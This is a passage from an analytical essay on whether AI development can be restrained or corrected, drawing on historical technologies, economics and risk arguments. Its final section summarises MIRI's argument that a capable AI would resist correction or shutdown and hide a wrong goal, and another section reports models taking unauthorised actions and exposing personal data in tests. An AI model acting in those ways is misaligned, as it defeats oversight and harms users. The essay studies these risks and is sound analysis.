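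Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. Suppose the survivors start out thinking it equally likely that the inventions are harmless or that each has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Some philosophers argue that survival is evidence because it is more likely if the inventions are harmless, so the probability of the dangerous hypothesis falls from 50 to about 11 percent. Others argue that anyone who can ask the question must have survived, so survival is not evidence and the probability stays at 50 percent. Maas mentions this problem as the "anthropic shadow".

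Near misses offer a way around this problem, because they leave witnesses. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian translation of a 2026 essay from that American journal, describes several from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. A Soviet submarine nearly used a nuclear torpedo against American ships, and American planners prepared to invade Cuba without knowing how many nuclear weapons were there. The essay concludes that good management deserves less credit for 81 years without nuclear war than people like to think. The headline of Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on the essay, includes the warning that luck can run out.

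The historian Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that people choose historical comparisons partly for comfort. Someone who compares the present to the nuclear arms race already knows that humanity survived it, and this is reassuring even if nobody mentions it. He doubts that people would make these comparisons so lightly if the past events had ended in disaster. This does not make the comparisons wrong, but it is a reason to distrust the calm they bring.

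### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of concerns about harm that would not directly affect them. This criterion is meant to exclude technologies that were merely unprofitable. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then choose a promising one and ask, among other things, how much value people gave up and why they resisted.

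This rule deals with the problem of cost, but the project searches only for cases of resistance, so its results can't show how often people give in. The rule also leaves out anyone who stops out of fear for their own safety. For example, it excludes an army that rejects a weapon because the fallout would drift home, although a developer whose AI might kill everyone would be in much the same position.

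Jeffrey Heninger studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials for AI Impacts, which puts the value at stake at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. By comparison, the world was spending about $2 trillion a year on defence and around $100 billion a year on AI, though AI funding has since risen far above that. But much of the value would have gone to the public. Releasing a vaccine two months earlier would have saved many lives without earning its maker much more, since demand was not changing that quickly. AI Impacts cannot say whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance at all.

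AI Impacts mainly concludes that social norms can block a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. If Pfizer had ignored the regulators and infected volunteers with COVID-19 in a challenge trial, it would have risked its standing in medicine and perhaps its survival as a company, on top of any fine. Scientists have the most influence early on, while a field is small and a few prominent people can set its tone. People also remember disasters. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left black men with syphilis untreated. AI Impacts is unsure whether such events cause the opposition or only give it good examples.

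A norm can also prevent people from discovering that it is mistaken. For example, opponents of geoengineering call it unproven and block the experiments that could test it. In at least two of the three cases, nuclear power and challenge trials, restraint probably led to more deaths. So the project's best evidence that societies can stop developing a technology is also evidence that they can stop too early, before its risks outweigh its rewards.

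AI Impacts expects norms to be powerful in AI too, but has some doubts. AI is no longer a young field that a few scientists can steer, and a data centre training a dangerous system may look just like one updating a search engine. A more serious doubt is that the risk from AI may not grow in proportion to the number of systems. Two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, so a norm that prevents most plants from being built removes most of the risk. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, a norm that stopped 99 developers out of 100 might still fail.

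### Protesters and the choice of comparison

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, asked in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023) whether humanity had ever said no to a powerful new technology. He compared AI with other general-purpose technologies, such as printing and electricity, which spread through the whole economy and lead to further inventions. Among such technologies, attempts to hold one back succeed for a while and then fail.

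Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, disputes which past technologies are used for comparison. He argues that the best guide to whether a technology can be stopped is technologies that had similar forces behind them and similar reasons for stopping. A handful of rich companies develop frontier AI, amid rivalry between the United States and China, whereas electricity and the telephone, he says, came from individual tinkerers. Campaigners against AI mostly fear a future catastrophe, which makes them more like opponents of nuclear weapons than like the Luddites, who feared for their jobs.

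The American military funded the early internet, and large companies developed the transistor and the microchip, which weakens the argument about tinkerers. Harrison makes a stronger point when he says that the right comparison depends on the question. Past general-purpose technologies can help us guess whether AI will eventually spread, but they are a poor guide to whether a government could delay it by ten years. In one of Suleyman's own examples, Japan's rulers shut out most foreign technology for more than two centuries.

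Harrison then estimated how much protests had contributed to particular decisions. His measure is the probability of the decision with the protests minus its probability without them, so a score of 30 points could mean that protests raised the chance from 50 to 80 percent. He gave 40 to 70 points for specific British emissions targets in 2019, 30 to 60 for the cancellation of Harvard's geoengineering test, and 30 to 50 for Europe's halt on new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. Germany's exit from nuclear power got 10 to 30 points, and Sweden's decision not to build a nuclear bomb got 1 to 15.

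Harrison's numbers are educated guesses, based on only a few hours of work on each case, and he discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. He also chose technologies that people had restrained and that had attracted protests, so his sample contains few failed movements. He excluded the American supersonic airliner, for instance, because cost and technical trouble may have mattered more than the protests. Such exclusions make sense for his purpose, but they remove cases in which something other than protest restrained the technology.

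He also measured whether protests succeed, not whether the protesters were right about the danger. Geoffrey Miller, who commented on the study, more or less supports nuclear power, modified crops and geoengineering, but thought campaigners could still learn tactics from opponents of those technologies. Used this way, the study can help campaigners work out how to stop a technology, but it gives them no help in judging when one should be stopped.

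### What lasting restraint has in common

One of Harrison's cases, CFCs, shows how much a substitute can help. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they damaged the ozone layer. By the mid-1980s the chemical company DuPont saw that a worldwide ban could create a profitable market for replacements that it was well placed to make, and it supported the treaty. The United States also had reason to act even if nobody else did. Harrison cites an estimate that complying on its own would have brought the country $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion.

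The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof found similar patterns when she compared past weapons bans to judge the prospects for one on autonomous weapons. Bans tended to succeed when the weapon was ineffective or armies had other ways of doing the same job, when the rules were clear and narrow, and when others could identify violations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth use two broad tests for agreements on military AI: whether both sides want the limit, and whether they can feasibly apply and verify it. Maas's conditions for restraint also include public aversion and a long period of development without profitable products.

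| Feature | Why it helps | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | There are fewer parties to persuade and watch | Only nine countries have nuclear weapons | Two superpowers built most of the 70,300 warheads of 1986 |
| Visible violations | Cheats risk exposure and penalties | The ban on nuclear tests above ground | North Korea tested bombs that other countries could easily detect |
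| Available substitutes | Stopping costs little | CFCs | Geoengineering stalled without a cheap substitute |
| Low military value | Armies have little reason to cheat | Blinding lasers | The United States signed a test ban that ruled out very large bombs, for which it still saw a use |
| Public revulsion | Politicians and companies suffer if they go ahead | Human cloning | Warhead numbers kept growing through the mass protests of the early 1980s |
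| No profitable products along the way | No industry depends on the next step | Mirror bacteria | European governments stopped approving modified crops that companies were already selling elsewhere |

None of these features guarantees restraint, and people have sometimes held back when one or another was missing. With six features and perhaps a dozen well-documented cases, it is easy to find a combination that fits the past cases without predicting new ones. Low military value also nearly repeats the point that people drop unprofitable things. The features are more useful for judging how hard a limit would be to keep, but not whether it is in the right place, as the opposition to nuclear power shows.

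### Reasoning from the bomb to AI

The comparison with nuclear weapons has influenced AI policy more than any of the others, but people draw opposite lessons from it. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the law professor Tallarita (2026) finds that the scientists who built the first atomic bomb gave reasons much like those of today's AI developers. He concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will very probably build it. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* concludes from the same scientists that people in their position have considerable influence, and therefore responsibility. The Manhattan Project happened only once, so we can't test whether different scientists would have changed the outcome.

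Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The writers usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies can do great good and great harm and both matter to national power. They also acknowledge large differences. AI is software, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and experts disagree about its dangers in a way that nobody disagreed about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

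Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences, because it supplies ideas such as deterrence, widens the range of proposals people take seriously, and draws attention to methods that fail. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. One of the reviewed works concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and that rivals will reject any AI agreement that looks similar. Another uses Soviet spying at Los Alamos to argue that a leading AI developer could not count on secrecy to give it time for safety work at the end.

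These lessons depend on how suspicious rivals behave, so they can hold even though software is very different from uranium. However, Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations for AI. Scholars who found the comparison useless had less reason to write such works. The review is therefore better evidence that the comparison is sometimes useful than that it rarely misleads.

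Critics object most strongly to using nuclear controls as a template for AI. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that other countries can notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing borders, but no one can do much about an AI model once its developer has released it openly. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the approach flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* considers government control the decisive difference, since the American government started the bomb project, ran it and understood what it was making. Others object to how the comparison portrays the danger. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* warns that likening AI to a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and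 Collaboration*, prefers the Human Genome Project as a model.

International institutions also did less to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than people often assume. According to Minval Politika's translation, South Korea gave up its programme under American pressure, and Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. Switzerland stopped because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have the bomb and got it. These cases fit the view in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

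In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Gibbons (2026) argued that comparing AI to the Manhattan Project was misdirecting AI policy. American officials have used the comparison to justify going faster. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats from AI.

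She does find the comparison helpful for showing one danger, that of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a nuclear missile kills within about half an hour of the order, while most of the harm from a released model would come later, from people who misuse it. That delay gives others a chance to limit the damage if the company still controls the model.

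## Do the benefits of more capable AI level off?

The benefits of AI have not visibly levelled off, but so far they are small compared with the growth in what AI can do. Improving AI at work it already does well brings diminishing benefits, because the work it can't do still delays everything else. Each step in extending AI to that remaining work could add more benefit than the last.

### Useful for everything

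People who think AI differs from bombs and airliners in this respect rely on three premises:

1. A bomb or an airliner serves one purpose, and each improvement leaves less of that purpose unserved.
2. Intelligence, in the sense of a general ability to solve problems, helps with almost every purpose.
3. One of those purposes is invention, so greater intelligence also creates new uses for itself.

They conclude that the benefit of each further step in AI does not shrink, and that AI therefore has no ceiling. The second conclusion does not follow from the first, because a ceiling also depends on how much harm each step adds. If every step in the five-step example brought a benefit of 40, a sixth step that added a harm of 60 would still not be worth taking. Benefits that don't shrink raise the ceiling, but they remove it only if the added harm always stays below the added benefit.

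The investor Marc Andreessen made the broadest version of the claim in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023) describes the essay as setting out to dispel fears about AI and arguing that AI can "make everything we care about better". Andreessen had money at stake, as his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to TIME.

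Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, also has a stake, but he gives reasons that others can check. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines an AI system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that it would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He expects this progress to eliminate most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150 years.

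Amodei thinks that a handful of discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Examples include genome sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A few researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. Many also don't depend on one another, so a large number of virtual biologists could pursue them at once. Amodei thinks that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. But the CRISPR example relies on hindsight, since nobody knows how many other curiosities of the 1980s would have taken up a clever biologist's time and led nowhere.

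Amodei is less confident about the economy. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20 percent a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Ten years of such growth would raise annual income per person in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to about $12,400, close to China's level when he wrote. He says this could take five to ten years, but at 20 percent a year it would take the full ten.

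But he does not believe that the benefits of intelligence are unlimited. He proposes that people ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and he lists five things that limit these returns: the speed of the physical world, missing data, problems too complex to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Prediction can be sharply limited in systems like the weather. If a small error in a forecast doubles every day, each thousandfold improvement in the accuracy of measurements adds only ten days of useful forecasting.

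Amodei applies the same reasoning to AI that builds better AI. He expects this to happen but to matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will limit the results. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he gives no reason for AI to stop near the level of the best humans during those five to ten years, when it could become far smarter, faster and more numerous. The objection is fair about capability, but Amodei's footnote is about effects on the outside world, and a much smarter AI would still have to wait for cells to grow.

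### The steps AI does not speed up

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, five in the laboratory and five in trials on patients. If AI did all the laboratory work instantly, the drug would still take five years, so speeding up the laboratory work can at most double the speed of development.

If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. The table gives the result for several values.

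| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI does it 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The benefits of making AI faster level off, as each row shows. When AI does half of the work, going from ten times as fast to infinitely fast makes the whole process only 10 percent faster. But the benefits of extending AI to more of the work grow at an increasing rate until it does all of it. In the last column, extending AI from 50 to 80 percent of the work raises the overall speed from 2 to 5 times the original, and extending it from 90 to 99 percent raises it from 10 to 100 times.

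Amodei answers the drug example by arguing that AI would shorten the trials too. He blames much of their length on drugs that barely work, since researchers need large, slow studies to detect a small effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. If better drugs cut the trials from five years to one, the ten-year process would take one year. But he has no evidence yet that AI can design drugs that good, and a treatment for ageing would need long trials even if it worked well.

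Economists find a similar pattern in whole economies. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Computers do certain calculations very fast, but people still have to decide which calculations are worth doing, and Jones calls such slow tasks "weak links". Software makes up roughly 2 percent of the American economy, and an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer if nothing else changed.

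Past growth also came mostly from broader automation. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that about 87 percent of the growth in American businesses' productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had done only the tasks they did in 1950. The exact figure deserves little trust, because Jones and Tonetti had to use ChatGPT to work out which tasks machines took over in which year, a measurement they call "heroic".

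### Can thinking replace physical work?

Weak links hold back the economy only if nothing can replace them. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides production into a physical part and an intelligence part, which covers everything that people could do remotely. The effect of more intelligence depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements, which need each other, if it is below 1. A cook and a recipe are complements, so better recipes alone soon stop improving a meal.

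Suppose intelligence and physical work count equally, the amount of physical work stays fixed, and output starts at 1. If the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, ten times as much intelligence raises output to 1.8, and an infinite amount raises it only to 2. If the elasticity is 2, ten times as much intelligence raises output to 4.3, a hundred times as much raises it to 30, and output has no upper limit.

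Kording and Marinescu assume that thinking and physical work are complements, so in their main scenario the benefits of AI level off. But they base their estimate of how easily one can replace the other on studies of factories replacing workers with machines, which is a different kind of substitution. Thinking can sometimes replace physical work, as when a video call replaces a flight, and Amodei suggests that new laboratory methods could replace experiments on live animals. If AI also learned to design and run good, cheap robots, physical work would become abundant too. Kording and Marinescu expect this to be slow, since the price of an industrial robot took thirty years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000, while the price of a given piece of AI work currently halves about every six months.

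Forecasts of growth vary as widely as these assumptions. American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, Jones and Tonetti expect growth to reach only 2.5 percent by 2075. If it makes the whole economy develop like the computer industry, growth in their model becomes infinite around 2060, which in practice means the model is no longer a useful guide. The blogger Bayesian Investor notes in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent by 2040, and expects at least 30 percent. An economy doubles in 28 years at 2.5 percent growth, in less than six at 13 percent, and in less than three at 30 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly but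 still sides with the slow forecast.

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the slow forecasts leave out what is new about AI. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all tasks alike, but in practice companies would pay most for ideas that remove the worst bottleneck. The model has no separate place for AI that improves AI, or for digital workers whose numbers grow much faster than the human workforce. It also takes its main values from the past forty years or more, and AI may be changing them. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is easier than building a model with them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), in its survey of the research, describes a later model that incorporates them in part, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough.

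These replies make fast growth more plausible, but they do not show when it would come. Even in Jones and Tonetti's most extreme case, the explosion happens only once machines have taken over the last weak links. A long period of modest benefits therefore does not rule out a large benefit later. This reasoning is also dangerous, because a developer can use it to justify any step by pointing to a reward that nobody can check. The largest reward would come from AI that can do nearly everything people do, which is also the kind most feared by people who want to limit AI's capabilities.

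### Getting the benefits from narrower systems

If safer AI could provide most of the same benefits, the case for building the most general systems would be much weaker. The physicist Anthony Aguirre takes this view, as do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign for a halt to superintelligence. In *Can a technology really be stopped?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares say that people could keep using ChatGPT, and they favour exceptions for medical AI that has proper oversight and avoids "dangerous generality". They accept that society would miss some benefits from systems smarter than today's but not yet smart enough to kill everyone. In *Stop!*, the investor Geoff Ralston (2026) cites self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as examples of useful specialised AI. He adds that people have only begun to use the AI that already exists.

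Under Perrow's rule about alternatives, the benefit of general AI is only what it adds to specialised AI and to better use of present systems. Neither Ralston nor Yudkowsky and Soares estimate this added benefit, which probably varies a great deal by field. Driving is a self-contained job, so specialised AI that can drive a car provides the whole benefit. But research involves many different tasks, and a specialised tool that removes a fifth of the work from a project makes the project at most 1.25 times as fast.

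Amodei similarly complains that biologists think of AI as a method for analysing data. He envisions a virtual biologist that chooses the question, designs the experiment, directs the laboratory and invents new instruments. He describes AlphaFold as a narrow tool in a narrow domain. If he is right that the great discoveries come from connecting distant pieces of knowledge, specialised systems would miss many of them. A collection of specialised tools could cover more of the research process, with people making the connections, but progress would then be limited by how well people could make them.

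The case for narrow AI is thus strong for self-contained jobs and weaker for science in general. Ralston's second suggestion, using existing AI more widely, is stronger because it requires no new inventions. It would also mostly postpone the larger benefits of more capable AI, since a pause need not be permanent. How much harm a delay does depends partly on whether AI would reduce other dangers in the meantime.

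### Dangerous before it is reliable

In a July 2026 *Financial Times* column with Sarah O'Connor, John Burn-Murdoch argued that AI needs much less reliability to be dangerous than to be widely useful. An AI system that succeeds at half of its hacking tasks is already a serious threat. To replace human workers, it has to succeed nearly every time, across many kinds of task, including dealing with people and the physical world. O'Connor concluded that developers may already have built something capable of serious harm but still too unreliable for many useful jobs. India's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, summarised the column in Mint.

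Some arithmetic supports this. An attacker who can try again needs only one success, and if each attempt has a 50 percent chance of working, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 97 percent of the time. But a bookkeeping job with twenty steps needs every step to be right. An AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes the job without an error only 36 percent of the time. To raise that to 98 percent, it needs to be 99.9 percent accurate on each step.

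Reliability has also improved more slowly than average performance. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* describes tests by Rabanser and colleagues (2026), in which reliability trailed accuracy by a large margin and, on some measures, did not improve as models became more advanced. GPT 5.5 committed medium- to high-severity safety violations, such as taking unauthorised actions or exposing personal data, on 6 percent of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 12 percent. A company would not let a clerk with that record handle customers' accounts unsupervised. Both models have since had successors, so the exact rates may be out of date.

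For some work, the gap between the two thresholds is narrower than Burn-Murdoch suggests. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails, and a chemist can test ten suggested molecules and keep the one that works. They too can retry with little effort, so AI that succeeds half the time is useful to them. Attackers also face difficulties, since a failed attempt can alert the victim and many attacks need a long series of correct steps. How reliable AI must be depends more on who bears the consequences of its failures than on whether the purpose is good or bad, since criminals can often ignore their failures and a hospital can't.

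Even so, the timing matters for a ceiling on capabilities, because several harmful steps may come before the one that brings most of the benefit. O'Connor responds that developers should work on reliability instead of pushing capabilities higher. Nageswaran objects that making useful tasks succeed nearly every time "does nothing to drive the success rate of dangerous ones towards zero". He says companies will pursue reliability anyway because customers pay for it, whereas reducing the danger takes a deliberate decision.

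Jones reaches a similar conclusion from economics. Weak links slow the benefits of AI because every link has to improve, but they may speed up the harm because an attacker needs to break only one. In his example, a criminal could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had transformed the economy.

### What people have measured

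In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that AI's measured abilities had risen smoothly for a decade. Three years earlier, AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic. Now it was beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the best engineers he knew had handed over almost all of their programming to it. The benefits of more capable AI should level off last in mathematics and programming, because neither has to wait for physical processes such as cell growth. But progress in these fields is better evidence of what AI can do than of how much people gain from it. A solved problem is valuable to mathematicians immediately, but it may take years to become useful to anyone else, if it ever does.

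Kording and Marinescu collect the economic evidence up to 2025. In studies of particular tasks and occupations, AI raised productivity by 15 to 56 percent. Studies of the whole economy found much smaller effects. Humlum and Vestergaard used Danish government records and found that companies' adoption of chatbots had no effect on employment, and that workers who used them saved about 3 percent of their time. Bick and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of working-age Americans in August and November 2024. AI users said it saved them 5.4 percent of their working time, or 1.4 percent when averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use AI.

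The bottleneck calculation can reconcile these results. If AI cuts 40 percent from a task that fills a tenth of the week, the worker saves 4 percent of the week. But part of the gap exists simply because many people were not using AI. The American figures imply that only about a quarter were, which explains most of the difference between 5.4 and 1.4 percent. Companies were also slow to adopt it. One report found that only 5 percent of firms had successfully introduced AI tools built for their own business, against 40 percent for general chatbots.

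Kording and Marinescu consider these modest gains consistent with saturation, but the gains are equally consistent with a new technology that most people had yet to learn to use. The surveys also cover the chatbots of 2024, before programmers began handing whole jobs to AI. They measure the hours people believe they saved, which may not have led to extra output.

Research on human intelligence goes back further, and some of it suggests that the benefits level off, but it tells us little about machines that might outthink everyone, since the differences among people are small by comparison. Among the top 3 percent of earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as earnings rise, and a famous American study of gifted children rejected two future Nobel Prize winners because their IQ scores were too low. The productivity of scientific research is a better guide. It has been falling by 8 to 10 percent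 a year, so a fixed number of researchers achieves half as much after seven or eight years. Each additional researcher adds less, but this can also be a reason to want AI, because keeping up the pace of discovery requires ever more researchers and AI might supply them cheaply.

Small benefits may still be growing. To show that they have leveled off, researchers would have to repeat the same measurement as AI improves and find that each generation adds less than the last. Something like this has happened with older information technology. The cost of computing has halved about every two years, which makes it a thousand times cheaper after twenty, yet computers and communications never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, and their contribution peaked in the 1990s and 2000s. The Danish and American studies of AI are snapshots from its first years of wide use.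 So far, leveling off appears only in economists' models of AI, where it follows from the assumption that thinking cannot replace physical work.

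## Can mistakes with AI be corrected afterwards, as with earlier inventions?

People can correct most mistakes with today's AI as they did with boilers and airliners, by finding the fault and changing the design. This may not work for a system more capable than the people trying to correct it. Societies that took earlier inventions past the point where risk outweighed reward could usually pull back. If the worst failure of AI would leave nobody able to do that, people have to identify that point before they reach it.

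### Why a superintelligence might be beyond repair

Yudkowsky and Soares argue this most forcefully. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) sets out the reasoning and reports that the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments step in soon. The argument has five premises:

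1. AI systems that can finish long, difficult projects will pursue goals persistently.
2. Anyone who has such a system can copy it.
3. A system with the wrong goal will resist people who try to change it or switch it off.
4. AI systems will help to build more capable successors.
5. The worst failure would kill everyone, so nobody could repair it.

MIRI says a system has a goal if it keeps acting to bring about some outcome despite obstacles, whether or not it has wishes or feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for example, changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it but keeps playing to win. MIRI argues that any system that finishes a long project in an unpredictable world must behave similarly, or the first few obstacles would stop it. Companies want to sell such systems, so they have a commercial reason to make them persistent.

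Copying a system also copies its faults. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, worries that a faulty AI might seem to work so well that nobody notices the fault until millions of copies are running. But a developer can repair an AI by replacing the software on all its own machines within days, whereas strengthening the Comet airliner took years. Copies are most dangerous when the developer has lost control of them, for example after the model has been stolen or published.

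An AI system that persists in pursuing a goal would resist correction, because it would stop working towards that goal if people gave it a new one or switched it off. MIRI concludes that a capable system would treat both as obstacles, even without any instinct for survival, and might hide its real goal until people could no longer interfere.

This matters only if the AI system has the wrong goal, which is possible because developers do not write goals into a modern system. They adjust it automatically until its behaviour in training looks good, and more than one goal can produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution, which favoured people who left descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. The taste served its purpose until people invented junk food. Unlike evolution, developers can look for such a mismatch and train against it. MIRI replies that training against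 the visible signs of a bad goal may only teach the system to hide them.

Recursive self-improvement would leave less time for corrections. Suppose people take 12 months to develop one generation of AI, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The next generations take six months, three months and so on, and the endless series fits into 24 months. Inspectors who need five months to test a generation would still be testing the second when the fourth arrived. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, every generation takes 12 months. The time for corrections therefore shrinks only if AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder.

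Some well-informed people expect that to happen soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that developers might soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts that a self-improvement loop will begin within two to ten years.

According to MIRI, many of the problems that matter for superintelligence do not arise in systems too weak to be dangerous. Developers can learn little from a system that could not escape if it tried about what it would do if it could. They would therefore have to get some things right on "the first critical try". For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to gamble with the whole species, though they accept several other risky technologies on the If Anyone Builds It site. Mirror bacteria might pose a similar risk,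 but AI is unusual in also offering large profits at every step before the critical try.

Nielsen thinks control gets too much attention. In his view, the danger comes from the power a superintelligence confers, whoever directs it. A doomsday cult could use a perfectly obedient one to do enormous damage. If he is right, developers could build AI that never resists human control and still leave people exposed to irreversible harm.

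### Betting everything on one coin

Alexander turned the argument into a problem about gambling in "Kelly Bets on Civilization", published on Astral Codex Ten in 2023. He was answering the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had pointed out that opponents of nuclear power felt certain they were saving the world and ended up harming it. Alexander agrees with him about nuclear power. He thinks science and technology are excellent bets, but that nobody should stake everything on a single bet, however good.

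In his example, a gambler can bet any sum on a coin flip each day, double or nothing, and has a 75 percent chance of guessing right. Each dollar bet returns $1.50 on average. A gambler who bets everything ten days in a row ends up with either 1,024 times the original sum or nothing. The chance of ten correct guesses is 0.75 to the power of ten, or 5.6 percent, so the average result is a 58-fold gain, even though the gambler loses everything in the other 94.4 percent of cases.

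John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 which stake makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a double-or-nothing bet with a probability *p* of winning, the best stake is a fraction 2*p* − 1 of the gambler's current wealth. Here *p* is 0.75, so the gambler should bet half. A win multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. In the long run three-quarters of the flips win, so the growth factor per flip is 1.5^0.75 × 0.5^0.25, or about 1.14.

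| Share of wealth staked each time | Average wealth after ten flips | Long-run growth per flip |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.2 times the start | 10% |
| 50% | 9.3 times | 14% |
| 75% | 24 times | 8% |
| 90% | 41 times | −9% |
| 100% | 58 times | Ruin, sooner or later |

The average rises with the stake all the way to 100 percent. Long-run growth peaks at half and turns negative above about 84 percent.

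Alexander says that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means risking everything. If people try ten inventions like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, a few people die in accidents and the rest live in safety and plenty. With ten inventions like AI at the same odds, the chance that anyone survives is 1 in 1,024.

Several readers pointed out in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that this last figure depends entirely on the odds he assumed. If each invention had a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all ten would be 99 percent. The calculation also treats the ten outcomes as independent, although they might be linked. If present methods for controlling superintelligence are equally likely to work on every such system or on none, the chance of surviving ten systems is 50 percent, the same as for one.

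Readers also objected that Kelly's rule does not refute the advice to maximise expected benefit. The rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which suits someone who values each doubling equally, but someone who values each extra dollar equally should stake everything on every favourable bet. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a strict follower of the rule would refuse any chance of total ruin. Alexander accepts that people should sometimes take such a risk. He imagines that the first vaccination had a one in 100 billion chance of producing a germ that killed everyone. Kelly's rule gives him no way to decide which of these risks are acceptable.

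Under Kelly's rule, the best fraction to stake never exceeds the probability of winning, however large the prize. A near-infinite prize, which one reader suggested might change the answer, would therefore have only a limited effect on it.

The greatest difference is that a gambler can choose how much to stake, while nobody can risk only half of humanity's survival on a superintelligence. Another reader replied that AI research consists of many small bets, such as Stockfish and ChatGPT, and that developers can raise the stakes as long as the bets turn out well. This is good advice while every loss is small, but it fails if MIRI is right that the small bets give little warning about the large one.

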